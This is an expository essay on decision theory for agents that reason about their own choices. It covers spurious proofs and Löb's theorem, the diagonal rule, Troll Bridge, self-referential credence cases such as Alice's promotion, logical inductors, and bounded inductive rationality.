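A reader of the 2018 post *Decision theory* made a more careful proposal. The agent always keeps an infinitesimal chance of taking either note, and looks for a proof of how its payoff depends on p, the probability that it takes the $10. The correct formula is 5 + 5p. Garrabrant replied with a case in which the agent has a twin with the same code, and both get nothing if they choose differently. The agent disregards any proof about which note it will take itself, because there is always a chance that it will take the other. But if it can prove that its twin takes the $5, it can also prove that its payoff is 5 − 5p. The proposal did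 not specify what to do with two conflicting formulas, so Garrabrant assumed that the agent then takes the $5 by default. Thus, if it is provable that both take the $5, both do, and it follows by Löb's theorem that both take the $5.

The reader answered that the twin would have the same infinitesimal chance of choosing differently, so the agent could not prove what the twin does. That seems a fair answer to this case, but it requires the agent to know that the doubt about its own choice also applies to everything else that depends on the same code. Garrabrant complained that the proposal drew a line between the agent and its environment without explaining where it should go.

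### Belief without Löb's theorem

Ahrenbach looks for logics of belief in which one cannot derive Löb's theorem at all. The logician Raymond Smullyan had pointed out that a person who believes statements is in many ways like a system that proves them. If we read □ as "the agent believes", the proof of Löb's theorem goes through for any agent that meets four conditions:

- It can consider self-referential sentences such as ψ.
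- It draws the conclusions that follow from its beliefs.
- It believes every theorem of the logic.
- If it believes something, it believes that it believes it. (Logicians call this positive introspection, and line 4 of the proof depends on it.)

The usual logic of belief includes the last three conditions, and adds that the agent never believes a contradiction. Since this is a theorem of the logic, the agent believes that it never believes a contradiction. It therefore also believes "if I believe a contradiction, then the contradiction is true", so by Löb's theorem it believes a contradiction. In the usual logics of knowledge, whatever the agent knows is true, and the agent knows this about every statement, so by Löb's theorem it knows every statement.

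Ahrenbach's solution is to give up positive introspection. He also gives up negative introspection, the principle that an agent that does not believe something believes that it does not believe it, because this would bring positive introspection back. In one of his two logics, an agent that believes something does not believe that it doesn't know it. In the other, which is weaker, an agent that believes something does not *know* that it doesn't know it. Both logics keep the principles that knowledge is true and that beliefs are consistent. He considers dropping these instead, but he thinks that the whole history of Western philosophy supports the first, and that without the second the logic would merely describe people who contradict themselves.

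This limitation is reasonable for people, who often fail to notice what they believe, but it is not clear that a program that reasons by proof could have it. If a statement is provable in arithmetic, it is provable that it is provable, and choosing different axioms for belief does not change this. Ahrenbach treats such programs separately. The logic of provability contains Löb's theorem but stays consistent because it leaves out the principles that whatever is provable is true and that no contradiction is provable. Giving up the theorem might also be a disadvantage, because some programs that can read each other's code use it to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Ahrenbach leaves open whether agents with his logics would cooperate too.

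An agent can make this mistake without using Löb's theorem. Suppose a trusted friend tells the agent that it will take the $5, and the agent believes her. It can then infer "if I take the $10, I get nothing" from her prediction alone. If it acts on that conditional, it takes the $5, and her prediction comes true.

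## Forbidding an agent to prove what it will do

The friend who predicts that the agent will take the $5 is right only because the agent goes along with her prediction. If the agent instead defied such predictions, taking the $10 as soon as it became certain that it would not, she would be wrong. Nobody who knew that the agent followed this rule could consistently predict that it would take the $5. Researchers in agent foundations call this the diagonal rule, or playing chicken with the universe.

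### What the rule secures

Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, explains the rule by comparing it to the classic argument that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Any such predictor would be wrong about a program that looks up the prediction about itself and does the opposite. An agent can likewise respond to a prediction about its own choice by doing the opposite.

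The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* has an oracle that tells it whether a statement is provable from the axioms of arithmetic. It chooses in three steps:

1. For each option in turn, ask whether the axioms prove "I do not take this option". If they do, take it at once.
2. If there is no such proof, find for each option a payoff that provably follows from taking it. (If some option has no provable payoff, give up.)
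3. Take the option with the highest payoff.

Step 1 is the diagonal rule. Suppose the axioms proved "I do not take A" for some option A, and let A be the first such option in the list. The agent would learn this in step 1 and take A, so the axioms would have proved a falsehood. So if the axioms prove only truths, the agent's background beliefs never rule out an option, and the theory of every option is consistent.

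It follows that each option has at most one provable payoff. In Newcomb's problem, the axioms prove that taking one box brings $1 million. If they also proved that it brings $42, they would prove that the agent does not take one box, which the rule excludes. The rule also blocks the spurious proof about the $5 and $10 notes. An agent that proved "if I take the $10, I get nothing" could combine this with the obvious "if I take the $10, I get $10" to prove that it does not take the $10, and the rule would then make it take the $10.

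Benson-Tilsen argues that for simple agents that know the order in which they search for proofs, the diagonal rule is the only way to guarantee the best choice.

Levi and Spohn wanted to forbid a deliberating agent to hold certain beliefs about its choice. The diagonal rule instead arranges the agent's behavior so that the agent has no proof on which to base those beliefs.

### When the axioms need to be sound

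Axioms are *sound* if everything they prove is true, which is a stronger property than consistency. The halting-oracle post originally claimed that if the rule ever made the agent act, the axioms would be inconsistent. After a reader objected, Slepnev changed "inconsistent" to "unsound".

To see why, suppose there are two options and the agent checks option 1 first. If the axioms prove "I do not take option 1", they also prove that this proof exists, because one can verify a proof mechanically. They also prove that the agent takes option 1 if such a proof exists. The axioms then prove both that the agent takes option 1 and that it does not, so for the first option, consistency is enough to rule out such a proof.

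Now suppose the axioms prove "I do not take option 2". The agent finds no proof of "I do not take option 1", so it moves on to option 2 and takes it. But to prove that the agent takes option 2, the axioms would have to prove that "I do not take option 1" has no proof. Consistent axioms cannot prove this. Inconsistent axioms prove everything, so proving that even one statement is unprovable would amount to proving the axioms' consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

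For example, an agent's axioms could be those of arithmetic plus the false statement that the axioms of arithmetic are inconsistent. By Gödel's theorem, this enlarged set is consistent. It implies that everything is provable, including "I do not take option 1", and therefore that the agent takes option 1. The agent thus proves that it does not take option 2, and so it takes option 2. Its theory of the option it takes is therefore inconsistent, even though its axioms are consistent.

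An agent without an oracle can use a finite version of the rule, looking only at proofs up to some length. Consistency is then enough for every option, because the axioms prove the result of any finite calculation, including an unsuccessful search. But the finite rule achieves less. Once the agent has chosen, a long enough proof retraces its calculation and shows that it does not take the other options. The theories for those options are therefore inconsistent, and the rule only keeps the agent from discovering this before it chooses.

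Nesov works out how far the search has to go. Suppose each option's correct payoff has a proof of length L or less. If the agent also found a proof within that length that an option had a spurious payoff, it could combine the two into a proof that it won't take that option, and the combined proof would be only slightly longer than 2L. The agent should therefore check all proofs up to about that combined length before comparing payoffs. A reader objected that changing the limit changes the agent's code, which could make the correct proofs longer. Nesov agreed, and said that L has to be a bound that still holds after the change. It does hold in Newcomb's problem, because the correct proofs there do not depend on how the agent works.

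### Whether an agent should be able to know its decision

One critic complained that being unable to prove what it will do is a serious limitation for an agent, and that nobody had shown this limitation to be necessary. He also worried that an agent without it would contradict itself. The agent might prove that it takes one box, infer that taking two would bring it $10 billion, and so take two.

Nesov replied that this can't happen if the axioms are consistent. An agent that proves that it takes one box does take one box, so whatever else it proves must lead it to take one box. It might prove, for example, that taking two boxes would cost it $300. He saw nothing wrong with an agent knowing its decision, only with its choosing an option *because* of that knowledge rather than because of the option's consequences. The diagonal rule makes it easier to prove that the agent doesn't do this.

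On this view the rule is a precaution, not a principle of rationality, which seems right. Hieronymi's prospective parent, who is still deciding whether to adopt a child but is already certain that she will, can decide for good reasons without defying her friend's prediction. A program that acts on the first proof it finds lacks her judgment. The precaution also seems to do little harm, since an agent with sound axioms never has to carry it out by taking an option it has ruled out.

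Agents sometimes benefit from being predictable, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Nesov points out that the rule excludes only proofs of unconditional statements like "I cooperate". The agent may still be able to prove "if I cooperate, so does the other player", which is what it needs to cooperate.

Nesov also considers applying the rule to someone else's decision. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is so weak that the agent can calculate its prediction. The agent then knows what is in the opaque box and takes both boxes, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. Nesov suggests that the agent should take both boxes if it can quickly prove that the predictor expects it to take one. That would make the favorable prediction hard to prove in advance, and might leave the agent simple enough for the predictor to understand. Wei Dai asked how an agent can tell which parts of the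 world to treat this way. Nesov answered that it might be good to treat all sorts of facts this way, as long as the agent can still work out how they depend on its choice, but he left this as an open problem.

### A consistent theory that is wrong

People who require consistent theories want an agent to be able to learn from them what would happen if it took each option. A variant of the five-and-ten problem shows that consistency does not guarantee this. Option 2 pays $5. Option 1 pays $10, or nothing if it is provable that the agent does not take option 1.

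A program that always took option 1 would get $10, because sound axioms cannot prove that it does something else. Consider an agent that follows the diagonal rule and checks option 1 first. If the rule does not make it act, the agent takes option 1 when it can prove that option 1 brings $10, and otherwise takes the safe $5. Let Q be the statement "if I take option 1, I get nothing".

1. Suppose that Q is provable and that the agent takes option 1.
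2. One possibility is that the diagonal rule made it do so. Then "I do not take option 1" is provable.
3. The other possibility is that it proved "if I take option 1, I get $10". Together with Q, this implies that the agent does not take option 1, so "I do not take option 1" is again provable.
4. In both cases option 1 pays nothing.
5. So if Q is provable, Q is true. This argument used only the code of the agent and its world, so the axioms prove □Q → Q.
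6. By Löb's theorem, Q is provable.

The agent therefore takes option 2 and gets $5. It can't also prove that option 1 brings $10, since it could then prove that it does not take option 1, and the rule excludes this.

In the last section, the agent that took the $5 had an inconsistent theory of taking the $10. Here the theory of the better option, option 1, is consistent, as the rule guarantees. But because this theory contains "I get nothing", it also contains "it is provable that I do not take option 1". Together with "I take option 1", this implies that the axioms prove something false. Since the agent checks option 1 first, the theory also implies that the axioms are inconsistent. By Gödel's theorem, the axioms cannot refute their own inconsistency, so no contradiction follows. The theory is consistent only because it includes the false claim that arithmetic is inconsistent.

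The problem might seem unfair because the payoff depends on what is provable about the agent. For any agent, one can set up a world that punishes it whatever it does. But in such a world the agent would be punished even if it chose differently, whereas in this problem choosing differently would apparently get it $10. An agent whose axioms are strong enough to prove that ordinary arithmetic is consistent could also solve this problem, but one could then pose the same problem about that agent's axioms.

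The agent also has no warning, which is worrying. If option 1 simply paid $10 when arithmetic is consistent and option 2 paid $10 when it is inconsistent, the agent could not prove what either option pays, and we would not expect it to choose well. But in the problem above, it proves exactly one payoff for each option.

### The troll under the bridge

In *Troll Bridge*, Demski presents a similar result by Sam Eisenstat as a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll who lives under it will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. In the first version, the agent has a dumb reason if its logic is inconsistent.

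| | Arithmetic is consistent | Arithmetic is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | +10 | −10 |
| Do not cross | 0 | 0 |

The agent looks for proofs of each option's payoff and takes the option with the highest provable payoff. It can prove that staying yields 0, so it crosses if it can prove that crossing yields +10, and otherwise stays. This agent already follows the diagonal rule, because if it could prove that it does not cross, it could prove by explosion that crossing yields +10, and it would cross.

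Let R be "if I cross, I get −10".

1. Suppose that R is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has proved "if I cross, I get +10". Together with R, this gives a proof that it does not cross.
3. It is then provable that the agent has a proof that crossing pays +10, and therefore that it crosses. Since it is also provable that it does not cross, the axioms are inconsistent.
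4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if R is provable, R is true. The axioms prove this as well.
6. By Löb's theorem, R is provable.

The agent is certain that the bridge would blow up, and stays where it is. (Demski applies Löb's theorem one step earlier, while still assuming that the agent crosses. A reader pointed out that this is not valid in general. The order above avoids the problem, because "I cross" is already the "if" part of R.)

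Demski is bothered by this agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up, but he does not blame it for staying. The agent acts only on what it can prove, and it cannot prove that the bridge is safe, because it cannot prove that arithmetic is consistent. It seems the agent should be unsure whether the bridge would blow up.

### An agent that can take risks

In the second version, the agent has credences and can take a calculated risk. It gives a credence of 0 to anything it can refute. If its credence that it will cross is 0, it crosses, and if its credence that it will stay is 0, it stays. Otherwise it takes the option with the higher expected utility conditional on taking it, and stays if there is a tie. The first of these clauses is the diagonal rule again, and it keeps the agent from dividing by 0. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that clause.

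Suppose again that R is provable and that the agent crosses. Expected utility can't be its reason, because it is certain that crossing brings −10 and staying brings 0. So it must be crossing because its credence in crossing is 0, and the troll therefore blows up the bridge. Hence if R is provable, R is true, and by Löb's theorem R is provable. The agent now expects −10 from crossing, so it stays.

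The size of the loss makes no difference. Suppose the loss from an explosion is only 0.000001 and the gain from a safe crossing is still 10. An agent that weighed the risk would cross unless it was more than 99.99999% sure of an explosion. Demski's agent stays anyway, because its credence in an explosion if it crosses is 1.

Both arguments depend on details of the agent's code. A reader noted that the first fails if the agent crosses by default when it proves nothing useful. Demski replied that one can adjust the troll so that it also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses by default. He added that it would be worrying if an agent reasoned sensibly only with the right default.

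Another reader thought that an agent that had not worked out all the consequences of its beliefs would cross, since it might be 99% confident that crossing yields +10. Demski replied that such an agent still accepts a proof once it sees one, and that this proof is short. The reader then raised a better objection, about what "provable" means. If it means provable in principle, an agent that has not found the proof of R can still cross because of the expected utility, and the argument fails. If it means provable by this agent with its limited resources, Löb's theorem in its usual form does not apply. Demski granted that this complicates things but pointed to a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length.

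Letting the agent learn from experience that the bridge is safe does not block the argument. Many learning agents sometimes choose at random so that they try every option. This gives the agent some experience of each option, much as the diagonal rule gives it a consistent theory of each. But crossing at random is also a dumb reason to cross, so the troll blows up the bridge on those occasions. Demski reports, without giving the proof, that the argument applies even to an agent that gradually improves its credences about mathematics as it calculates more. Such an agent may cross safely for a long time, getting +10 each time, until it finds the proof and never crosses again. An agent that proved nothing and started out confident that crossing was good would keep crossing.

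Demski calls the situation a catch-22. An agent needs the diagonal rule to avoid spurious proofs, but the rule makes it vulnerable to the troll. He does not recommend dropping the rule, since spurious proofs are a much more common problem than trolls.

### Whether the agent is making a mistake

Some of Demski's readers think that the agent reasons correctly. One restates the first version this way: if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that it is consistent. But only an inconsistent reasoner can prove its own consistency, so the bridge blows up, and the agent should not cross. Another adds that the agent is right about what kind of agent it is, because anyone who knew its code and saw it step onto the bridge should conclude that its logic was inconsistent and move away.

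On the opposing view, the agent treats its own act as evidence about logic. Demski compares this to the smoking lesion, a standard objection to evidential decision theory, which evaluates an option by conditioning on it. In this example, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a desire to smoke and cancer. An evidential decision theorist may refuse to smoke because smokers tend to have cancer, even though refusing doesn't prevent it. Demski's agent likewise refuses to cross because crossing would be evidence that arithmetic is inconsistent, even though staying put doesn't make it consistent.

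Evidential decision theorists reply to the smoking lesion that a smoker can notice her desire to smoke, and once she has taken it into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion. But Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, argues that this fails if the correlation is perfect, for example if an infallible predictor has told her that she will smoke if and only if she has the lesion. The reply fails for the same reason in the bridge problem, where the agent has proved that crossing leads to an explosion.

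Eisenstat makes a related diagnosis in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, which presents the problem without the troll. The safe option pays 5, and the other pays 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes the second option only if it can prove that doing so pays 10, but there is a proof that doing so pays 0. Eisenstat says that this proof reasons backward, from the act to the proof search that caused it. The logic is valid, but to find out what an act would cause, one should hold its causes fixed and follow its effects. He knows of no good way to do this when the causes are facts about what is provable.

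Demski defended the second view with the example of a chess player who sees that she could put her queen in danger and force checkmate in four moves. She then reflects that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she decides against the move. A reader answered that this can be sensible, because if your skill varies from day to day, a tempting but risky move may well be a sign that you are playing badly today. Demski conceded the point, and now objects only if the reasoning is circular, so that the player thinks the move is bad *only* because she would play badly after it, and thinks she would play badly only because she had made a bad move. He admits that the agent in the first version may not be reasoning in a circle, since it has an independent reason to think that crossing would be dumb: it needs a proof of safety and can't have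 one. The agent with credences has no such reason, because it could have crossed as a reasonable gamble.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. R is true of both agents, and an observer who saw either one start to cross would be right to rely on it. But the agent with credences has no reason to avoid crossing except that it accepts the argument for R. In the second version, a program that simply crossed would get +10. Gaifman holds that an agent's reasons may refer to an option but not to the choosing of it. This principle would rule out the argument for R, which depends on why the agent would have chosen to cross.

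### Deduced and learned expectations

The agents in this section all use what might be called an *inferential* theory of counterfactuals. To predict what would happen if they took an option, they add "I take this option" to their background beliefs and see what follows. The diagonal rule was meant to save this method by ensuring that nothing absurd follows. The method still fails against the troll, even though the background beliefs are consistent with each option. Demski concludes that any agent whose expectations always match what follows logically will fail to cross.

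One reader suggested keeping the method but stopping before the agent finds the proof of R. He would tell himself that he is a fairly reasonable person, cross, and avoid thinking about it further. Demski objects that this needs a rule for when to stop. The proof is so short that the agent would have to stop very early, when its other conclusions are still unreliable.

Demski prefers a theory one might call *subjective*. The agent learns what to expect from each option instead of deducing it. These expectations have to match what it observes when it takes an option, but they need not agree with everything it can prove about options it does not take. If it has crossed many similar bridges safely, it can expect +10 from crossing this one, and cross.

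The same reader found it alarming that an agent should ignore a proof. He imagined a troll that blows up the bridge whenever an agent crosses despite a proof that crossing is bad. Demski answers that this troll punishes anyone who does not reason inferentially, so staying off its bridge would be right. He also thinks the agent's expectation would conflict with logic, not with reality, because an agent that crosses safely gets the +10 it expected.

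A subjective theory would let an agent have a sensible opinion about an option even if its theory of that option is inconsistent. The agent with the two notes could be certain that it will take the $10 and still expect $5 from the other note, because $5 notes have always brought it $5. But experience corrects expectations only about options the agent takes, so it would not help the agent that believes $10 notes are poisonous.

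## When no stable degree of belief fits the agent's own choice

An agent that learns what to expect from each option can cross the troll's bridge, because its confidence that the bridge is safe has no effect on the bridge. But sometimes an agent's expectations do affect what happens. Noticing its own credences can then give the agent a reason to change them, even if it has proved nothing about its own conduct. In some cases, it would have such a reason whatever its credences were.

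### Two boxes and a promotion

Suppose that a predictor can read an agent's credences and puts a prize in whichever of two boxes the agent thinks itself less likely to take, or tosses a fair coin if the agent thinks both equally likely. The agent knows this and knows its own credences. If its credence that it will take the left box is 0.7, it can infer that the prize will be in the right one. That is a reason to take the right box, so it should become less confident that it will take the left. But if its credence falls to 0.3 before the predictor acts, the prize will go in the left box, and the same reasoning pushes the credence back up. A credence of 0.5 is the only one the agent has no reason to revise.

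When the agent's credence in taking the left-hand box is 0.5, each box is equally likely to contain the prize, so the boxes tie. The agent has ruled out neither option, and its theories of both can be consistent, but it cannot use them to decide which box to take. It has to pick one without knowing beforehand how it will pick. If it knew that it always takes the left-hand box in a tie, its credence in taking that box would be 1, and the prize would be in the right-hand box.

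*Paradox and Belief* (Caie 2011) discusses another case of this kind, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper called Death in Damascus. A man can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo. He is certain that Death will be in whichever city he is in tomorrow, although his decision doesn't cause Death to go there. Once he decides on either city, he is certain that he would have escaped by choosing the other. Some theorists therefore give him the further option of a "mixed decision", which assigns a probability to each city.

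The second case is worse. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore 2016) adapts it from Hilary Greaves. Alice is up for promotion, but her insecure boss only promotes people who seem to lack confidence. Alice is bad at pretending, so if she applies, she will get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below 0.5. Suppose she knows this and knows her credence.

- If it is below 0.5, she will get the promotion. She can work this out, so her credence should be 1, which is not below 0.5.
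- If it is 0.5 or more, she will not get the promotion. She can work this out too, so her credence should be 0, which is below 0.5.

No value from 0 to 1 is stable. The agent with the two boxes could settle at 0.5 because it was still uncertain about the coin and about how it would break the tie. Alice's credence determines the outcome whatever its value, so once she knows her credence, she has no uncertainty left about the outcome.

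Alice's theory of applying can be consistent. If her credence that she will get the promotion is 0.3, then "my credence is 0.3", "my boss promotes anyone whose credence is below 0.5", "I apply" and "I get the promotion" can all be true together. Her problem is that her credence in the last statement is only 0.3. A requirement to have a consistent theory of every option would therefore neither rule out her situation nor help her resolve it.

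### Caie's case against coherence

In Caie's version, an agent called Alpha considers the sentence "Alpha's credence that this sentence is true is not above 0.9". Alice's reasoning, with 0.9 in place of 0.5, shows that three assumptions conflict: that rationality requires coherent credences, that Alpha knows exactly what its credence is, and that an agent that has been rational so far can always remain rational.

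In 2011 Caie thought that giving up any of them had serious drawbacks. One could say that Alpha is in a dilemma and will be irrational whatever it believes, as some causal decision theorists might say about the man in Damascus. Caie objects that we should criticize someone's beliefs only if she could have had others that didn't deserve criticism. Or one could say that a rational agent would never believe itself to be in this position. Roy Sorensen, and also Andy Egan and Adam Elga, have argued that nobody can rationally take herself to be an *anti-expert* about a claim, meaning that the claim is true exactly if she does not believe it. But trusted friends could tell Alice all about her boss, and Caie calls a view on which she should ignore them "ostrich rationality".

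He argued at the time that philosophers who give up part of classical logic because of the Liar paradox should do the same for statements about Alpha's credence. One way is to stop assuming that the credence must either be above 0.9 or not be above it. The argument then fails, because it deals with only these two cases. This proposal is little help to anyone who wants to keep classical logic.

Caie also warned that anyone who gave up coherence would have to explain where the arguments for it go wrong. His *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013) offers such an explanation, which Campbell-Moore sets out in detail. Joyce's accuracy argument favors credences that are more accurate whatever the world is like. Caie replies that Alice should compare credences by how accurate each would be *if she had it*. If her credence is 0.3, she will get the promotion, so it doesn't matter how accurate 0.3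 would have been if she hadn't.

The table applies this to four pairs of credences. As before, the score is the sum of the squared distances from the truth, and lower is better.

| Credence that she gets it | Credence that she does not | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | She gets it | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | She does not | 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | She does not | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
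| 0.5 | 1 | She does not | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |

No coherent pair of credences scores better than 0.50, and no pair at all scores better than 0.25. In the last row, Alice is certain that she will not get the promotion, and she is right. Her credence that she will get it is 0.5, the lowest it can be without getting her promoted. So if she cares only about accuracy in Caie's sense, she should have credences of 0.5 and 1 in two claims of which exactly one is true.

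The Dutch book argument does not help defend coherence here. Campbell-Moore points out that a bookmaker can exploit any credences in such a case, coherent or not. If Alice's credence in the promotion is 0.5 or more, he sells her a ticket on it at that price, and the ticket loses. If her credence is lower, he buys such a ticket from her, and it wins. Coherent credences protect Alice from sets of bets that lose money in every possible situation, but this bookmaker needs only a bet that loses in the situation her credence brings about.

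### Whether to judge a belief by what it brings about

Campbell-Moore, who first replied to Caie in 2015, thinks we should reject Caie's way of measuring accuracy because it has too many strange consequences. Suppose the boss also promotes people whose credence is exactly 0.5. The best pair is then 0.5 and 0 instead of 0.5 and 1, so changing the boss's rule at a single point reduces the sum of Alice's credences from 1.5 to 0.5. Campbell-Moore shows that Caie's criterion can also require an agent to have different credences in logically equivalent sentences, or even a credence below 0 if nothing else forbids it. Its requirements can also depend on how one measures inaccuracy.

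Someone who has already accepted incoherence may not be troubled by all of this. The most awkward consequence is about self-knowledge. In the new version, Alice's credence is 0.5, which is low enough for her to be promoted. If she knows her credence and the boss's rule, she should be certain of the promotion, yet under the criterion her credence should stay at 0.5. The argument began by assuming that Alice knows what she believes, but if she drew the obvious conclusion from this knowledge, she would not have the credences that the argument supports.

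There is also a more general reason to doubt that a belief's effects can make it rational. Suppose a powerful friend promises to make ten of your guesses about tomorrow come true if you become certain that there is no table in front of you. Becoming certain would make you more accurate overall, but you would be believing something against plain evidence in return for a favor. Caie's own dissertation distinguishes what it is useful to believe from what the evidence supports. If you have conclusive evidence that your best friend is defrauding you, epistemic rationality requires you to believe it, even if you would be better off not knowing. Alice's case is less extreme than the table case, because her belief affects only its own truth. But she too would be choosing a credence for its effects. She has no evidence that the promotion is as likely as not, and stays at 0.5 only because a lower credence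 would get her promoted.

Campbell-Moore suggests that the agent should instead judge possible credences from the point of view of the credences she has now. This avoids rewarding a belief for its effects, but it does not give Alice a stable credence. If her credence is 0.3, she can tell that she is on course for promotion, so 1 looks most accurate. Once she moves to 1, the most accurate credence looks like 0, and once she moves to 0, it looks like 1 again. Campbell-Moore connects her suggestion with a theory that describes an endless sequence of such revisions, in which it is hard to identify any stage as the correct one. She recommends that agents in such cases not use their credences as betting prices. Following Gaifman's acyclicity principle, Alice could keep her own credence out of her reasons, but she would then have to ignore the one fact that settles whether she gets the promotion.

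Other proposals drop the assumption that Alice's credence must be a single number. In one theory from Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (2015), some sentences about their own probability have only a range of values. Her thesis also considers agents whose belief state is a set of credence functions. To see how this could help, suppose that Alice's state contains both a credence of 0 in the promotion and a credence of 1. Revising each in the way just described turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the set stays the same. In *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, Bowen (2021) argues that a rational agent should suspend judgment about such a sentence.

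These answers seem right about how little Alice is in a position to believe, but they are less useful if she has to decide whether to apply. Suppose applying takes her a week's work. If her credence in success is a range from 0 to 1, the expected value of applying ranges from the value of certain failure to the value of certain success, so she needs a further rule to choose.

### Logical inductors

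One can also keep coherence, at least approximately, and drop the assumption that the agent knows exactly what its credence is. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes such reasoners, called *logical inductors*. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them day by day, while a separate program slowly proves theorems.

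The probabilities work like prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.5 means that anyone can buy or sell a share for 50 cents. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling at each day's prices. It exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A market is a logical inductor if no trader that is reasonably quick to compute can exploit it. This is a weaker requirement than avoiding every Dutch book, which would require knowing every logical truth. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet the weaker requirement.

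Suppose there is one sentence for each day, of the form "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". Each is true exactly if the inductor gives it a probability below 0.5 on its day. If the price were 40 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could buy a share on each of those days and make 60 cents every time, because the sentence would be true. If the price were 60 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could sell a share on each of those days and keep the 60 cents, because the sentence would be false. A logical inductor can therefore misprice these sentences by 10 cents only finitely often. The same reasoning applies to any smaller gap, such as a tenth of a cent, so the price converges to 50 cents. In general, if the threshold is p, the probability converges to p.

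But every day the price is either below 50 cents or not, so a trader that could react to the exact price could determine whether the sentence was true. The definition of a trader prevents this by requiring the amount it buys or sells to change continuously with the price, so it cannot switch at exactly 50 cents from buying a whole share to selling one. If it buys at lower prices and sells at higher ones, there must be a price in between at which it does neither, and the market can settle at that price.

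In practice, the price fluctuates very slightly around the threshold. Garrabrant and colleagues explain this by imagining a friend who owns a precise brain scanner and asks how likely you think it is that "you will assign probability <80% to this claim at precisely 10am tomorrow". Becoming confident that the claim is true would make it false, and becoming confident that it is false would make it true. Your credence ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will measure it as above or below 80%, and you think the claim is about 80% likely to be true.

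These small fluctuations remove the contradiction because they leave the reasoner uncertain whether its credence is above or below 0.5. The argument about Alice depended on her knowing this. A logical inductor learns whether one of its probabilities lies within a certain interval, provided that the probability is not too close to either endpoint. An inductor in Alice's position could therefore be almost certain that its credence was between 0.49 and 0.51 without knowing whether it was below 0.5. It could then coherently have a credence of about 0.5 in the promotion and about 0.5 in its denial.

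By Caie's standard, this is worse than 0.5 and 1. But a trader could run an ordinary Dutch book against a market with prices of 0.5 and 1, repeat it every day and make unlimited profits.

The imprecision also matters when an inductor considers its later opinions, which it usually trusts. *Logical Induction* (2016), a longer account of the same work, explains that an inductor assigns a claim a probability of at least 95% given that it will later be more than 95% confident of it. Now take a sentence that is true exactly if the inductor's *later* credence in it is below 0.5. The inductor correctly assigns this sentence a very low probability given that the later credence is exactly 0.5, but a probability of roughly 0.5 given only that the later credence is extremely close to 0.5. In this case, it is reasonable for the inductor to trust its later credence only if it doesn't know too precisely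 what that credence will be.

The solution gives up exact self-knowledge, which is a small loss. Its bigger weakness is that it applies only in the long run. The probability converges to p over an infinite series of sentences, but Garrabrant and colleagues admit that the known bounds on how long this takes are poor. Alice has one boss and one application, and the theorem does not determine what her credence should be today. Garrabrant and colleagues also point out that a logical inductor does not make decisions, and that it is unclear whether it has good beliefs about what would follow from impossible suppositions.

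### Estimates without theories of the options

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) report in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that having a logical inductor maximize expected utility fails to turn it into an agent, because it is difficult to say what would happen if the agent acted otherwise. This difficulty arises in the market because a trader, like the bookmaker who has to refund his tickets, cannot make money from the agent's mistakes about an option it never takes. They say that having the agent choose at random can get around this, but they don't think rationality should *require* an agent to randomize.

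Their own theory does without beliefs about every option. An agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each round it chooses an option, states one estimate of the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory does not define what the other options would have paid. The agent also considers a set of hypotheses, such as all those that a computer can evaluate within a certain time. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. An agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

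- *No overestimation.* In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- *Coverage.* If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have good grounds for rejecting it. It must have tested the hypothesis by doing what it recommended, and the total shortfall of the rewards below the promises in those tests must grow without limit.

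Neither condition is of much use alone. An agent that always expects no reward never overestimates, but it rejects hypotheses whose promised rewards materialize. If it always expects the maximum reward, it doesn't reject any hypotheses, but it overestimates.

To apply this to the two boxes, we have to change the predictor, since the theory gives the agent no credences about its own choice. The predictor now runs the agent's program and puts a prize worth 1 in whichever box the program does not choose. The agent then gets 0 in every round, so by the first condition its estimates must fall to 0 on average. Some hypotheses always recommend the left box and promise 1, and others do the same for the right box. The agent can reject them only if it keeps testing them, so it has to take each box infinitely often, but it may do so in any proportion. It never has to decide what it would have got from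 the other box, so it doesn't contradict itself.

The agent does worse here than in the original case, where it could expect half the prize, because a predictor can work out everything that a fixed program will do. Now suppose that the agent has a third option, letting a coin choose the box, and that the predictor cannot foresee how the coin will land. This option yields 0.5 on average. Some hypotheses recommend the coin and promise slightly less than 0.5. The coin yields at least that much in the long run, so the agent cannot keep rejecting these hypotheses. It must learn to get at least 0.5 on average, which it can do only by using the coin almost every time.

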